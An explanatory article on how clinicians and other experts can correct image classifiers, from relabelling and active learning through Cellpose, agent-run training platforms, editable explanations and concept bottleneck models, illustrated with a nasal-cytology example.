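The neutrophil centre is the average of 20 examples from the vendor. The cytologist labels 20 red neutrophils, whose embeddings average (2.2, 0.6), and the centre moves halfway towards that average, to (1.6, 0.8). The red neutrophil is now closest to the neutrophil centre, but so is a rather pale eosinophil at (2.2, 1.4), which the classifier used to get right.

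| Cell | Squared distance to eosinophil centre | To old neutrophil centre | To new neutrophil centre | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red neutrophil (2.2, 0.5) | 0.89 | 1.69 | 0.45 | Eosinophil (wrong) | Neutrophil (right) |
| Pale eosinophil (2.2, 1.4) | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.72 | Eosinophil (right) | Neutrophil (wrong) |

The pale eosinophil is misclassified, even though the cytologist never relabelled it, because moving one centre shifts the boundary between the two categories for every cell. She can fix this by also labelling eosinophils from the same slides. If the eosinophil centre is also based on 20 examples, and she adds 20 that average (2.6, 1.2), it moves to (2.8, 1.1). The squared distance from the pale eosinophil to its own centre falls to 0.45, against 0.72 to the neutrophil centre, and the red neutrophil is still classified correctly. The correction works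 here only if she also labels cells that the classifier was already getting right, whereas people who use these tools to fix mistakes naturally label the mistakes.

Most tools train a slightly more flexible layer, which fits the boundary to the labels instead of placing it halfway between two averages. This can prevent some collateral errors, but no layer can distinguish a red neutrophil from an eosinophil if the frozen network gives them the same embedding.

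### Which examples to label

Crayons had no guidance for users on which pixels to label or when to stop. A later thesis, *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, tried to address this with active learning, in which the software chooses which examples the user labels. A common method is uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases where the model's two highest scores are closest. For example, the software would show a cytologist a cell that scores 0.55 for eosinophil and 0.40 for neutrophil (a margin of 0.15) before one that scores 0.90 and 0.08 (a margin of 0.82).

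Labelling the least certain examples first saves effort when mistakes lie near the decision boundary. It can fail in the clinic if the stain makes the classifier confidently wrong. A neutrophil stained so red that it scores 0.90 for eosinophil would stay near the bottom of the list, even though it is the most useful cell to label.

Software can guard against this by combining different ways of choosing examples to label. In *The Search for Squawk*, Dumoulin, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of choosing recordings of birds and frogs, using collections that experts had already labelled in full. Showing the highest-scoring clips often worked best for rare sounds, because true examples of them are hard to find. For more common sounds, showing clips from across the range of scores worked better. Combining the ten highest-scoring clips with a spread of others did well for both.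 In the clinic, the top of the list would include the neutrophils that the classifier had confidently misread.

Another approach is to suggest image patches that differ from those the expert has already labelled, as the nuclei-labelling system in *Biological data annotation via a human-augmenting AI-based labeling system* does. The expert first labels 20 objects of each type, and the classifier then retrains after every five more.

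### From an idea to a classifier in half an hour

Google's Teachable Machine made this kind of training available in a web browser. A user records examples of each category with a webcam or microphone, then presses a button to train the classifier.

In *Agile Modeling*, Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) tested a more elaborate version with 14 volunteers, each of whom built a classifier for a different idea, such as "gourmet tuna" or "healthy dish". The volunteer first typed phrases describing the idea and things easily confused with it, such as "canned tuna". The software used these phrases to find 100 images, which the volunteer marked as belonging or not. The software then trained a small network on frozen embeddings and ran five rounds of uncertainty sampling with 100 images each. Rating an image took about 1.7 seconds, and the whole process took 24 minutes on average.

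The researchers compared the results with a zero-shot classifier, which matches images to the name of the category and needs no labels. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. After five minutes of a volunteer's time, the new classifiers were at least 3% better than the zero-shot classifier, and after 24 minutes they were 16% better. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. With one of the two embeddings tested, the classifier trained on the first 100 labels did worse than the zero-shot one.

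For the seven harder ideas, 600 labels from the volunteer produced a better classifier than 3,000 from paid online workers who had read the volunteer's instructions. One volunteer, for example, counted only real stop signs in traffic, not drawings or posters of them. The volunteers also labelled the test images, so the results measure how well each classifier matched one person's judgement. About half the test images were positive, but in ordinary use most of these things are rare, so false alarms would matter more.

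Ecologists have used the method to find animal sounds in recordings. Dumoulin and colleagues describe a system that cuts recordings into five-second clips and computes an embedding for each with a network trained mainly on birdsong. An ecologist supplies one example of a sound, the software finds similar clips, and the ecologist marks which ones contain the sound. The system then trains a linear layer on these labels in under a minute. In one comparison, volunteers listening through seven hours of Hawaiian recordings needed more than four hours to find 137 songs of a common bird. Reviewing the 500 best matches from a search took less than 20 minutes and yielded 472 clips with the song.

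The researchers trained classifiers for seven kinds of fish sound on Indonesian coral reefs with a total of 3.09 hours of reviewing. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a clip with the sound above a clip without it, and the lowest score was 0.968. Classifiers for three Christmas Island birds took less than 45 minutes each and scored at least 0.955. The classifier for adults of the 'alawī, an endangered Hawaiian bird, scored only 0.826. Reviewers often found the calls of a similar species among its top-scoring clips. The ecologists had left that species, the most likely source of confusion, out of the training data. The cytologist would make a similar omission if she labelled red neutrophils but no eosinophils from the same slides.

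These times cover only the reviewing. The Christmas Island project had 268,576 hours of audio, and its team needed a high-performance computing cluster to compute the embeddings. Running a classifier over everything then took about an hour on a desktop computer.

People with disabilities could also benefit from recognisers they teach themselves. Bernardo, Zbyszyński and colleagues (2017) mention control interfaces for disabled people in *Interactive Machine Learning for End-User Innovation*, and have used the method to develop musical instruments played with gestures. A deaf person might teach a phone the sound of her doorbell, or a blind person might teach it to find his keys. But the deaf user can't hear whether a passing lorry spoiled the recording, and the blind user can't see whether the keys are in the picture. A tool for them would need another way to check the examples.

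### Cellpose and retraining a whole network

Cellpose, a widely used program for biologists, retrains the network itself. It segments images, outlining each cell without identifying its type. In *Cellpose 2.0* (2022), Pachitariu and Stringer added a way for users to adapt the model. The user runs an existing model on an image, corrects the wrong outlines and draws any missing ones. The software then retrains the model, starting from its existing weights, and applies it to the next image. Each retraining takes less than a minute on an entry-level graphics processor.

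In a test on breast tissue, the original model ignored nuclei that had no visible cell body around them. The annotator drew 82 outlines on the first image, 32 on the second, and fewer on each image after that. Across five images, the annotator drew 167 outlines, compared with 663 when outlining every cell from scratch, and the resulting model was nearly as good as any the researchers trained. The work took one to two hours. One person trained and judged all the models, which kept the style of outlining consistent, but the test doesn't show how well other biologists would do.

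Pachitariu and Stringer argue that adaptation is necessary because experts legitimately disagree. Some annotators outline the whole cell and others only the nucleus, so no single model can suit everyone. Cellpose lets users change a model that is already in use, contrary to the claim by Esposito and colleagues that low-code tools do not allow this. A biologist who has used Cellpose for a year can correct a few images and continue with a model adapted to them.

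The successor, Cellpose-SAM, replaces the part of the network that interprets the image with one from Segment Anything, a large general-purpose segmentation model. *Bridging Foundation Models and ASTM Metallurgical Standards for Automated Grain Size Estimation* (2026) applies Cellpose-SAM to metal grains. Specialists can still adapt it with very little data. For example, *HyperBank* (2026) retrained it on a handful of images from each dataset.

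Users who want to train Cellpose on three-dimensional images have to type commands or write Python, which *MorphoNet 2.0* describes as inaccessible for most experimental biologists. MorphoNet's developers built a graphical alternative. Cellpose's ordinary graphical interface still leaves users with technical choices, such as how many passes to make through the training images. The default is 100, but one laboratory's instructions, *Detailed Protocol for Segmentation and Quantification of Overlapping Prospore Membranes using DeMemSeg*, call for 10,000. More passes can improve a model, but they can also make it memorise its examples, and they take longer. In *Single cell resolution 3D imaging and segmentation within intact live tissues*, 100 passes through 3,468 image slices took about two hours and 2,000 took 42 hours.

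### Customising, replacing and closed models

Cellpose users customise a model, since the task stays the same and training starts from the existing weights. The volunteers who built a classifier for gourmet tuna had no model to start from, so they were creating a new one. The ecologists' work is harder to categorise because they took their embeddings from a working birdsong classifier, but discarded its answers and kept only its way of representing sound.

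The cytologist is customising the existing classifier if she adds her labelled examples to the vendor's and uses both to adjust the last layer, because the rest of the network and the categories stay the same. If she trains a new layer on her own labels alone, she has replaced the classifier's decisions. The new layer would also recognise only the cell types she had labelled, so it might miss a rare one that the old classifier could identify.

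Much of this isn't possible with a closed model. A clinic that receives only labels has no weights to adjust and no embeddings to build on. Receiving scores as well helps a little, because software can treat them as a very short embedding and train a layer on them. The vendor could also offer retraining as a service. Pchelnikov and Pchelnikov (2026), in *CellDX AI Autopilot*, say that big commercial suppliers of pathology software don't let customers build their own classifiers, although as founders of a competing product they have an interest in saying so.

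But the clinic still has its images, so it could pass them through a freely available network, train a small layer on the resulting embeddings, and use that layer as a second model to recheck every "eosinophil" call. This would work with labels alone. The second model could remove false calls but not find the 20 missed eosinophils.

This kind of layer also depends on the network beneath it staying the same. If an update changes the embeddings, the old centres are no longer valid, and the clinic has to recompute the embeddings of its labelled cells and retrain the layer.

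### An agent that runs the training

CellDX AI Autopilot, which the company HistAI presented in May 2026, goes further than a graphical interface by letting the user talk to an AI agent, a language model that can carry out a series of steps with other software. The agent does not have to be specialised in pathology, because the platform supplies it with "skills", documents that list the available actions, recommended procedures and things it must not do.

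A pathologist might ask for a classifier that distinguishes two types of breast cancer. The agent checks which slides in the platform's collection are suitable, then proposes how to divide them, which training method to use and which settings to try. The pathologist can question or change the plan. Training runs on rented processors while the agent watches for signs of trouble, such as a model that does much better on its training slides than on others. The agent then reports the results in clinical language and asks whether to put the classifier into use, which the skills forbid without explicit approval.

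The platform again relies on a frozen network. It cuts each slide into 500 to 50,000 small squares and represents each square by a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. Only the slide as a whole is labelled with a diagnosis. By default, the classifier learns to give each square an importance score. It converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same exponential formula that ordinary classifiers use to compute category scores. It then multiplies each square's embedding h_i by its weight a_i and adds the results to get a single list of numbers for the slide, Σ a_i h_i. A small network assigns this list to a category. The weights also show which parts of the slide counted most.

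The agent also chooses the settings, which usually requires experience. It tunes them in pairs, fixing the best values for one pair before moving on to the next. The three stages have 12, 12 and 9 combinations, so this takes 33 short training runs instead of the 1,296 (12 × 12 × 9) needed to try every combination. This method could miss a good combination if settings in different pairs affect each other.

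The agent should also refuse to train with fewer than 20 examples in a category. It normally sets some slides aside for a final test, using a 75/15/15 split (these percentages add up to 105), but the test set may contain as few as five slides per category. With five, one slide changes the measured recall by 20 percentage points.

Pchelnikov and Pchelnikov say that a pathologist can go from a question to a trained model in hours instead of weeks. However, they report no accuracy figures or study with pathologists, and their comparison of agent-guided training with models set up by experts is still under way. The platform's limits would also exclude the nasal clinic. It classifies whole slides, not single cells, and only slides stained with H&E, the standard pink and purple tissue stain. Users can choose from more than 66,000 slides in the company's collection but cannot yet add their own.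 The workflow ends when a classifier goes into use, with no step for feeding later corrections back into it, so the complaint by Esposito and colleagues about low-code tools does apply here.

TissueLab, an open-source system, would suit the cytologist better. A clinician asks a question in words, and an agent plans the analysis, writing code where necessary (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis*). The clinician can inspect the intermediate results and relabel cells, and the system updates a small classifier on top of frozen networks in about ten seconds. The developers report 94.9% accuracy in counting tumour cells in colon cancer after 10 to 30 minutes of feedback. In *SpatialFinder*, which uses the same software, a pathologist starts from automatic labels for every nucleus and corrects a small, representative selection, which is almost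 exactly what the cytologist wants to do.

### The skills that remain

Agents like these remove most of the need to program, at least for tasks their developers anticipated. Users must still decide what belongs in a category and apply that decision consistently. A cytologist is well qualified to do this, more so than any programmer.

Choosing the examples is harder, because it requires some understanding of how models learn. Pchelnikov and Pchelnikov give an example when they explain why their platform does not yet accept another family of stains. Those slides often carry a piece of control tissue next to the patient's sample. Unless a pathologist marks and excludes it on every slide, a classifier can learn to recognise the control tissue instead of the disease. The cytologist could cause a similar problem if all her new neutrophils came from stain batch 12 and all her eosinophils from other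 batches. The classifier might then learn that any cell that looks like batch 12 is a neutrophil. Her labels would all be correct, so an agent that saw only images and labels would be unlikely to detect the problem.

Bernardo and colleagues list other difficulties that remain even when users don't have to write code. Users may not know whether a model can learn a distinction from the available data and measurements, and they can find it hard to predict how the model will perform in future. A standard check is to test the model on held-out parts of the training data, but this can mislead when the user picked those examples to steer the model. This is one reason why judging a change is a separate skill.

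The agent can also misjudge the results. Pchelnikov and Pchelnikov acknowledge that their written skills guarantee nothing and that good advice depends on the language model using them. A pathologist with no training in machine learning has to approve the classifier based largely on the agent's summary, and the platform deliberately leaves technical details out of its descriptions.

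## Editing explanations that describe a model

When the cytologist relabels a red neutrophil, she gives the right answer but not the reason the old one was wrong. The training procedure has to infer the reason from the examples and may infer the wrong one, such as the general look of stain batch 12. Several research groups have therefore proposed that software should display a reason for each answer and let the user correct the reason as well. This reason is usually a post-hoc explanation, an account of the decision that a separate method produces afterwards. It may be a sentence, a list of words or a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that counted most. The effect of a correction depends on how the software uses it.

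### Rhino-Cyt

Rhino-Cyt does the same job as the invented clinic's classifier, but on real nasal smears. It finds the individual cells in an image and sorts them with a convolutional neural network, which detects small visual patterns and combines them into larger ones. The nine categories are ciliated, muciparous (mucus-producing), basal, striated and metaplastic cells, neutrophils, eosinophils, mast cells and lymphocytes.

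Esposito and colleagues designed a three-step interface for editing explanations. First, the specialist reviews a cell's predicted type and a short text justifying it. For a red neutrophil, the screen might show "eosinophil" and "the cell contains red granules". Second, she can change the type, the text or both. She might select "neutrophil" and write "the red comes from the stain, and there are no distinct granules". Third, the system logs what she did and adapts.

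It is unclear which part of the system adapts. Esposito and colleagues describe the third step as updating the system's "explanation model", but elsewhere they say that the log is used to retrain the AI model. This matters to the cytologist because, if only the part that writes the justifications changes, the system may still classify the next red neutrophil as an eosinophil, even with a better-worded justification.

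The paper lists several ways to update the model, including online learning, which adjusts a model after each new example, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, but it tests none of them. It also distinguishes decision trees from deep networks. In a decision tree, an explanation can correspond exactly to a step in the decision, so the software can apply an edit immediately. With a deep network, the software turns the feedback into additional training data. Rhino-Cyt uses a deep network, but Esposito and colleagues don't explain how to turn a sentence about granules into data that a network trained on images can use.

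Esposito and colleagues also describe the effect of an edit in two incompatible ways, as "direct, real-time adaptation" in a table of the interface's features and as "indirect, adaptive refinements over time" in a table comparing it with other approaches. The second description fits a convolutional network better. They leave the user studies to future work, along with the effect of edits on accuracy, ways to track that effect and protection against users' mistakes. Rhino-Cyt is therefore a design for customising a classifier, with no evidence yet that a cytologist's edits would reduce the false eosinophil calls.

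### A penalty for the wrong reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes how a user's correction can change a network's weights. The user marks the parts of the input that should not matter, and training then penalises the model for being sensitive to them. The method measures sensitivity with the gradient, which is how much the model's output would change if one input value, such as a pixel in an image, changed very slightly.

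Training always works by reducing a number called the loss. Ross and colleagues use this one:

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log(p_nk) + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log(p_nk))² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here n runs over the training examples, k over the categories and d over the values that make up an input, such as pixels. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where y_nk is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and p_nk is the model's score. The second term contains the user's correction, where A_nd is 1 if the user has marked value d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so only gradients at marked values add to the loss. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two extra penalties, and Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are of similar size.

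Suppose a much simplified classifier uses only two measurements of a cell, redness and granularity. It multiplies each by a weight and converts the total into scores for eosinophil and neutrophil. It gives a real eosinophil an eosinophil score of 0.9, and the cytologist has marked redness as irrelevant. The gradient in the second term equals (1 − 2 × 0.9) times the weight on redness. If that weight is 2, the gradient is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. Now suppose training lowers the weight to 0.5 and raises the weight on granularity enough to keep the score at 0.9. The square falls to 0.16, while the penalty for wrong answers stays at −log(0.9), or about 0.11. Without the second term, this cell would provide no basis for training to favour either version.

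Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square added in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant in every training image, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

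The clinic's problem is harder because the misleading redness is in the same place as the useful evidence. If the cytologist marked the body of the cell as irrelevant, the network would learn to ignore the granules as well. Marking only the red values of the pixels wouldn't help, because a red stain absorbs green and blue light and so changes the green and blue values too. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that marking is difficult when single input values, such as pixels, mean nothing to the user. The penalty would suit a clinic whose classifier had learned to rely on a smudge in the background.

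To use the method, someone must also be able to change the loss and compute gradients during training. A service that only accepts labelled examples for retraining does not allow this.

### Counterexamples from CAIPI

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) presents CAIPI, a method that turns corrections into ordinary labelled examples. CAIPI builds on active learning. For each case it selects, the software shows the model's answer and an explanation from LIME, a tool that alters parts of an input, records how the answer changes and fits a simple model to the results. Teso and Kersting call this cycle of showing and correcting reasons explanatory interactive learning.

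If the model's answer and reason are both right, the user does nothing. If the answer is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. If the answer is right but the reason is wrong, the user marks the parts of the example that should not have counted. The software then makes copies of the example, changes the marked parts at random, gives every copy the original label and retrains the model. A model that relies on the marked parts will get many of the copies wrong, so training pushes it to rely on other evidence.

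In the clinic, the most informative corrections would therefore come from cells the classifier gets right. Under CAIPI, the cytologist only relabels the 40 cells wrongly called eosinophils. But if the explanation for a correctly identified eosinophil highlights its redness, the cytologist marks redness as irrelevant, and the software makes pale, orange and bluish copies of the cell, all with intact granules and the label "eosinophil". It can also turn a pale neutrophil red and keep the label "neutrophil". At three copies per cell, correcting 30 cells would add 90 training images. A developer would first have to provide a tool that recolours cells realistically, because LIME normally works with regions of an image, not with properties such as colour.

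The correction could also be too broad. Redness is normally good evidence of an eosinophil, and the cytologist only wants the classifier to stop relying on it when there are no granules. Suppose the retrained classifier ignores colour entirely. False alarms fall from 40 to 5, but the classifier misses 12 more eosinophils, which it used to recognise by colour because their granules are out of focus. Precision rises to 93% and recall falls to 68%. If a miss counts as three false alarms, the weighted error total is 5 + 3 × 32 = 101, slightly worse than the original 100.

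Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on 70,000 pictures of clothing with misleading patches like Ross and colleagues' grey squares. Without corrections, a network got 48.2% of the test images right. Adding one altered copy of every training image raised this to 82.1%, three copies to 85.1% and five copies to 85.8%. Using the gradient penalty gave 85.3%. The corrections came from a simulated user that marked every misleading patch perfectly.

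Corrections also work only if the model can use them. On small coloured images, they had little effect on one standard type of classifier, which spread its weights over many features, but they clearly steered another that relied mainly on a few.

### Newer tests

The misleading squares and patches were designed to be easy to correct, but real images are messier. In *Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), a scientist corrected a network's explanations in plant phenotyping, the measurement of plants' traits. According to TU Darmstadt's *Trust in AI but not blindly*, the detection rate fell slightly after the corrections, but the network reached its conclusions for the right reasons.

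In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) tested the gradient penalty on six datasets. They also developed a stronger version, R4, because a gradient describes a network at only one input and can be very different at a nearly identical one. R4 penalises the largest gradient found across small changes to the irrelevant parts of the input. They measured average accuracy across groups of images and accuracy in the worst group, where relying on a misleading cue does the most harm.

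| Images | Measure | No correction | Gradient penalty | Best version of R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with misleading squares | Average | 63.9% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| | Worst group | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| Skin lesions | Average | 82.0% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| | Worst group | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% |
| Plants | Average | 70.8% | 74.5% | 82.7% |
| | Worst group | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% |

On skin lesions, the original penalty raised the worst group's score by 11 percentage points but lowered the average by almost 10. Ghitu and colleagues found that it had made the network insensitive to both relevant and irrelevant parts of the image. R4 improved both the worst-group and average scores. The original penalty's plant results varied so much between runs that its apparent gains there may be due to chance.

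Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. They used 1,830 photographs to train networks to classify the person shown as male or female, and tried to make the best network base its classifications on the person instead of the background. They ran 22 experiments with CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a combination of the two. Without corrections, the network was right 74.6% of the time. Only two experiments beat this, and the better one, with CAIPI, reached 75.4%, a difference of about two photographs in a test set of 257.

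The explanations improved far more than the answers. Satriani and colleagues measured how well each heatmap matched the outline of the person, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. One CAIPI experiment raised this score from 0.32 to 0.50, the best result, but accuracy fell to 66.1%, probably because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so background clues that had helped in training still helped in the test. In the experiments with grey squares, the misleading clue stopped working in the test images, so ignoring it immediately improved accuracy. The clinic is more like the grey-square experiments, because its stain has broken the usual link between redness and eosinophils.

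Satriani and colleagues also simulated the user, using the exact outlines of each person that came with the photographs. A cytologist would draw rougher outlines and make mistakes. However, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) found that at least the order in which people see good and bad explanations has little effect on their corrections.

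### EluciDebug

The best evidence from real users comes from a much simpler model. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. For each message, it shows which words counted towards each folder and how much. A separate chart has a pair of bars for every word the classifier uses. Users can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down.

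Dragging a bar changes the classifier directly. EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a method that multiplies together the probabilities of a message's words in each folder, takes account of how many messages the folder already holds, and picks the folder with the higher result. It estimates the probability of word w in folder c as

Pr(w | c) = (p_wc + F_wc) / (Σ p_xc + Σ F_xc),

where F_wc is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, p_wc is a small number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, and the sums run over all the words x that the classifier uses. Suppose it uses ten words, which occur 40 times in the hockey messages, and "player" accounts for four of those. Its probability is (1 + 4) / (10 + 40) = 0.10. If a user drags the hockey bar for "player" upwards until p is 11, the probability becomes (11 + 4) / (20 + 40) = 0.25. The other nine words become slightly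 less probable in hockey messages, because the total has grown.

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier started with five labelled messages in each folder, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled. For 30 minutes, 40 of them used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The clinic's classifier would have an F1 score of 0.73 for eosinophils.

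People with the full program labelled 47 messages on average, and the others labelled 182. The first group still built better classifiers, with an average F1 score of 0.85 against 0.77. They also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked, mostly because they could identify less obvious words that it relied on. Few people in either group understood that the number of messages in each folder also mattered.

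The comparison favoured the full program because the classifier used only ten words at a time unless someone added more, and only people with the full program could add them. They added about 34 words each. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the results using every word in the labelled messages, the group that had only labelled messages scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. That group had supplied almost four times as many labels, and it never did better when the number of actions was equal. Editing reasons therefore seems most useful when labels are scarce or slow to produce, as when each one needs a cytologist at a microscope.

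EluciDebug can't be transferred directly to the clinic. Its bars represent the numbers that naive Bayes multiplies, so moving a bar changes the calculation. Rhino-Cyt's network has no number for "red granules" that a user could drag. Newer tools such as CoExplain do also let people edit rules that a model computes with.

### The faithfulness objection

The difference between EluciDebug and Rhino-Cyt leads to the main objection to editing post-hoc explanations:

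1. A separate method produces the explanation after the classifier has made its decision.
2. The explanation may therefore name something that did not cause the decision.
3. Correcting a reason that was not the cause need not change the cause.

A user may therefore correct an explanation without correcting the classifier. Ross and colleagues state the assumption behind their method, which should work "if explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior".

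The objection doesn't apply equally to every explanation. It fails for EluciDebug, where the first premise is false. Gradients come from the network's own calculations, so they accurately describe its response to tiny changes, but they may be a poor guide to its response to larger ones. LIME's explanations are approximations. The objection is strongest for fluent text from a language model that is given the cell and the label but has no access to the network. Esposito and colleagues suggest this as one source of explanations for Rhino-Cyt.

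Two classifiers can give identical answers for different reasons. Suppose that in the vendor's images, every eosinophil is red and has granules, and no other cell is red or has granules. Classifier A responds only to redness and classifier B only to granules. They agree on all of the vendor's cells, so no test on those cells can tell them apart. Ross and colleagues created this situation with small coloured images that satisfied either both of two rules or neither. Their network always learned the same rule until they penalised it for using that rule, and then it learned the other.

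Faithful explanations would show "redness" for A and "granules" for B, revealing that A will fail in a clinic whose stain turns neutrophils red. The cytologist could then correct A before it made any mistakes. But a language model given only the image and the label couldn't distinguish A from B. It might well write "granules" for both, since that is the textbook description. The cytologist would then approve A's explanation, and A would keep counting red neutrophils as eosinophils. If the language model wrote "redness" for both, she would correct B for a fault it doesn't have.

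Explanations can differ even when the classifier is the same. Teso and Kersting ran LIME ten times for each prediction and kept the parts that appeared most often, because results could vary between runs. Ghitu and colleagues cite research in which people manipulated gradient explanations without changing the model's predictions. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) repeats Teso's warning that the post-hoc explanations in CAIPI, which he co-created, can be fragile and unfaithful.

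Users are unlikely to notice when an explanation misdescribes the model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three versions of a training session in which a classifier learned to sort small images. The classifier gave the same answers in all three. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed it had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations gradually came to match the rule, and fell to 12% when they never matched it. The students were right to use the explanations as evidence, but false explanations would have persuaded them just as easily.

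A partly correct explanation may be of little help. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants practised predicting an AI's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. During the 20 practice rounds, only the group with fully correct explanations did better than chance. People can also misread accurate explanations. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people and found that they often filled gaps in an explanation with plausible assumptions, without realising that information was missing. A cytologist who sees a heatmap centred on a cell's body might assume that the network responded to the granules, although the heatmap shows only which part of the image the network used.

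She can check a suspected cause without relying on the explanation. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for misleading cues in text classifiers, notes that a model may use only some of the cues in its training data, so researchers need to test which ones affect its answers. In the clinic, an engineer could make red neutrophils paler in the images, leave everything else unchanged and resubmit them. If the classifier now labels most of them as neutrophils, redness was the cause. The test works even if the classifier returns only labels.

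### Edits as training data

Supporters of editable explanations can reply that a correction may be useful even if the explanation was wrong. In CAIPI, for example, an altered copy might show a pale eosinophil with clear granules, which is still an eosinophil whatever led the network to its original answer. If the network relied on redness, training on the copy discourages that, and if it already relied on granules, the training should do little harm. The examples only have to be realistic and correctly labelled, so the method no longer depends on the explanation being faithful. Esposito and colleagues could use the same argument to defend their plan to convert edits into data points.

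This reply only partly answers the objection, because an unfaithful explanation can still determine which corrections the user makes. If the software displays "granules" for classifier A, the cytologist sees nothing wrong, and nobody creates the pale eosinophils or red neutrophils that would have fixed the classifier. A plausible false explanation is therefore more harmful than an absurd one, which she would at least object to.

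The software could avoid this by asking the user for a reason instead of offering one. *Talking Back* (2025) proposes such an exchange for a system that questions seemingly inconsistent labels. The cytologist labels a red cell as a neutrophil, and the software shows her a very similar cell that she labelled an eosinophil. She replies that the second cell has many more granules. The system then has to learn from both labels and the difference she described. Her reason comes from her own knowledge of cells, so the exchange doesn't depend on explaining the network's predictions. But to learn anything from her reply beyond the two labels, the software still needs a way to measure granules or to make new images that differ only in their granules.

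## Editing the attributes and rules a model computes with

The cytologist's best evidence is whether a cell has granules, but the clinic's software doesn't measure that. A developer can build a classifier that first estimates whether granules are present and then computes the label from that estimate. Users who change the estimate are editing a value the model uses, which avoids the objection that an explanation may misdescribe the model. The label can still be wrong after a user corrects the estimate.

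### Attributes first, then the label

A concept bottleneck model classifies in two steps. One part, g, estimates the attributes of an input x. Attributes, which researchers in this field call concepts, are properties people can name, such as granules or a lobed nucleus. Another part, f, computes the label, f(g(x)), from those estimates alone, which is why the attributes are called a bottleneck. When a user replaces an estimate, the software runs f again and shows the new label.

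The idea is older than deep learning, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave it its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 attributes, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The models graded X-rays at least as well as an ordinary network, but the best bird model was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

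Some networks predict attributes alongside the label but do not use them to compute it. Koh and colleagues point out that changing an attribute in such a network does not change the label. A screen that shows "granules: yes" next to "eosinophil" therefore does not prove that the label depends on the attribute. The clinic can test this by changing the attribute and checking whether the label changes.

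Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to hold one number per attribute, then training each number to match its attribute. This requires training images that experts have labelled for every attribute. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues note in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) that labelling a dataset for ten attributes costs ten times as much as labelling it for one. The clinic is unlikely to do this itself, so this example assumes the vendor supplies a concept bottleneck model.

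### A correct edit and a wrong label

To keep the arithmetic short, let this model use only two attributes, each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

score = 0.5 × granules + 2 × red stain − 1

A positive score means "eosinophil". Given a red neutrophil, the model wrongly detects granules, so the score is 0.5 (granules) + 2 (red stain) − 1 = 1.5. The cytologist corrects the error by setting granules to 0, but the score only falls to 2 − 1 = 1, so the label remains "eosinophil". She could get the right label by setting red stain to 0, but that would be false, because the cell is red.

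The problem is the weights, which make redness decisive regardless of the granules. Changing the weights might help. The table compares the original formula with two alternatives, where g stands for granules and r for red stain.

| Cell | g | r | 0.5g + 2r − 1 | 2g + 0.5r − 1 | g + r − 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red eosinophil | 1 | 1 | 1.5 (eosinophil) | 1.5 (eosinophil) | 0.5 (eosinophil) |
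| Pale eosinophil | 1 | 0 | −0.5 (other) | 1 (eosinophil) | −0.5 (other) |
| Red neutrophil | 0 | 1 | 1 (eosinophil) | −0.5 (other) | −0.5 (other) |
| Pale neutrophil | 0 | 0 | −1 (other) | −1 (other) | −1.5 (other) |

Swapping the two weights gives the right label for all four cells and agrees with the textbook, so the cytologist would probably choose it. But the table assumes the model always detects granules correctly. Suppose it detects them correctly nine times in ten, and that all eosinophils and no other cells have granules. With the weights swapped, the label depends only on the granule estimate. Among 1,000 cells, the model finds 90 of the 100 eosinophils but also mislabels 90 of the 900 other cells. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to 50%. If a miss counts as much as three false alarms, the weighted error total is 90 + 3 × 10 = 120, worse than the original 100.

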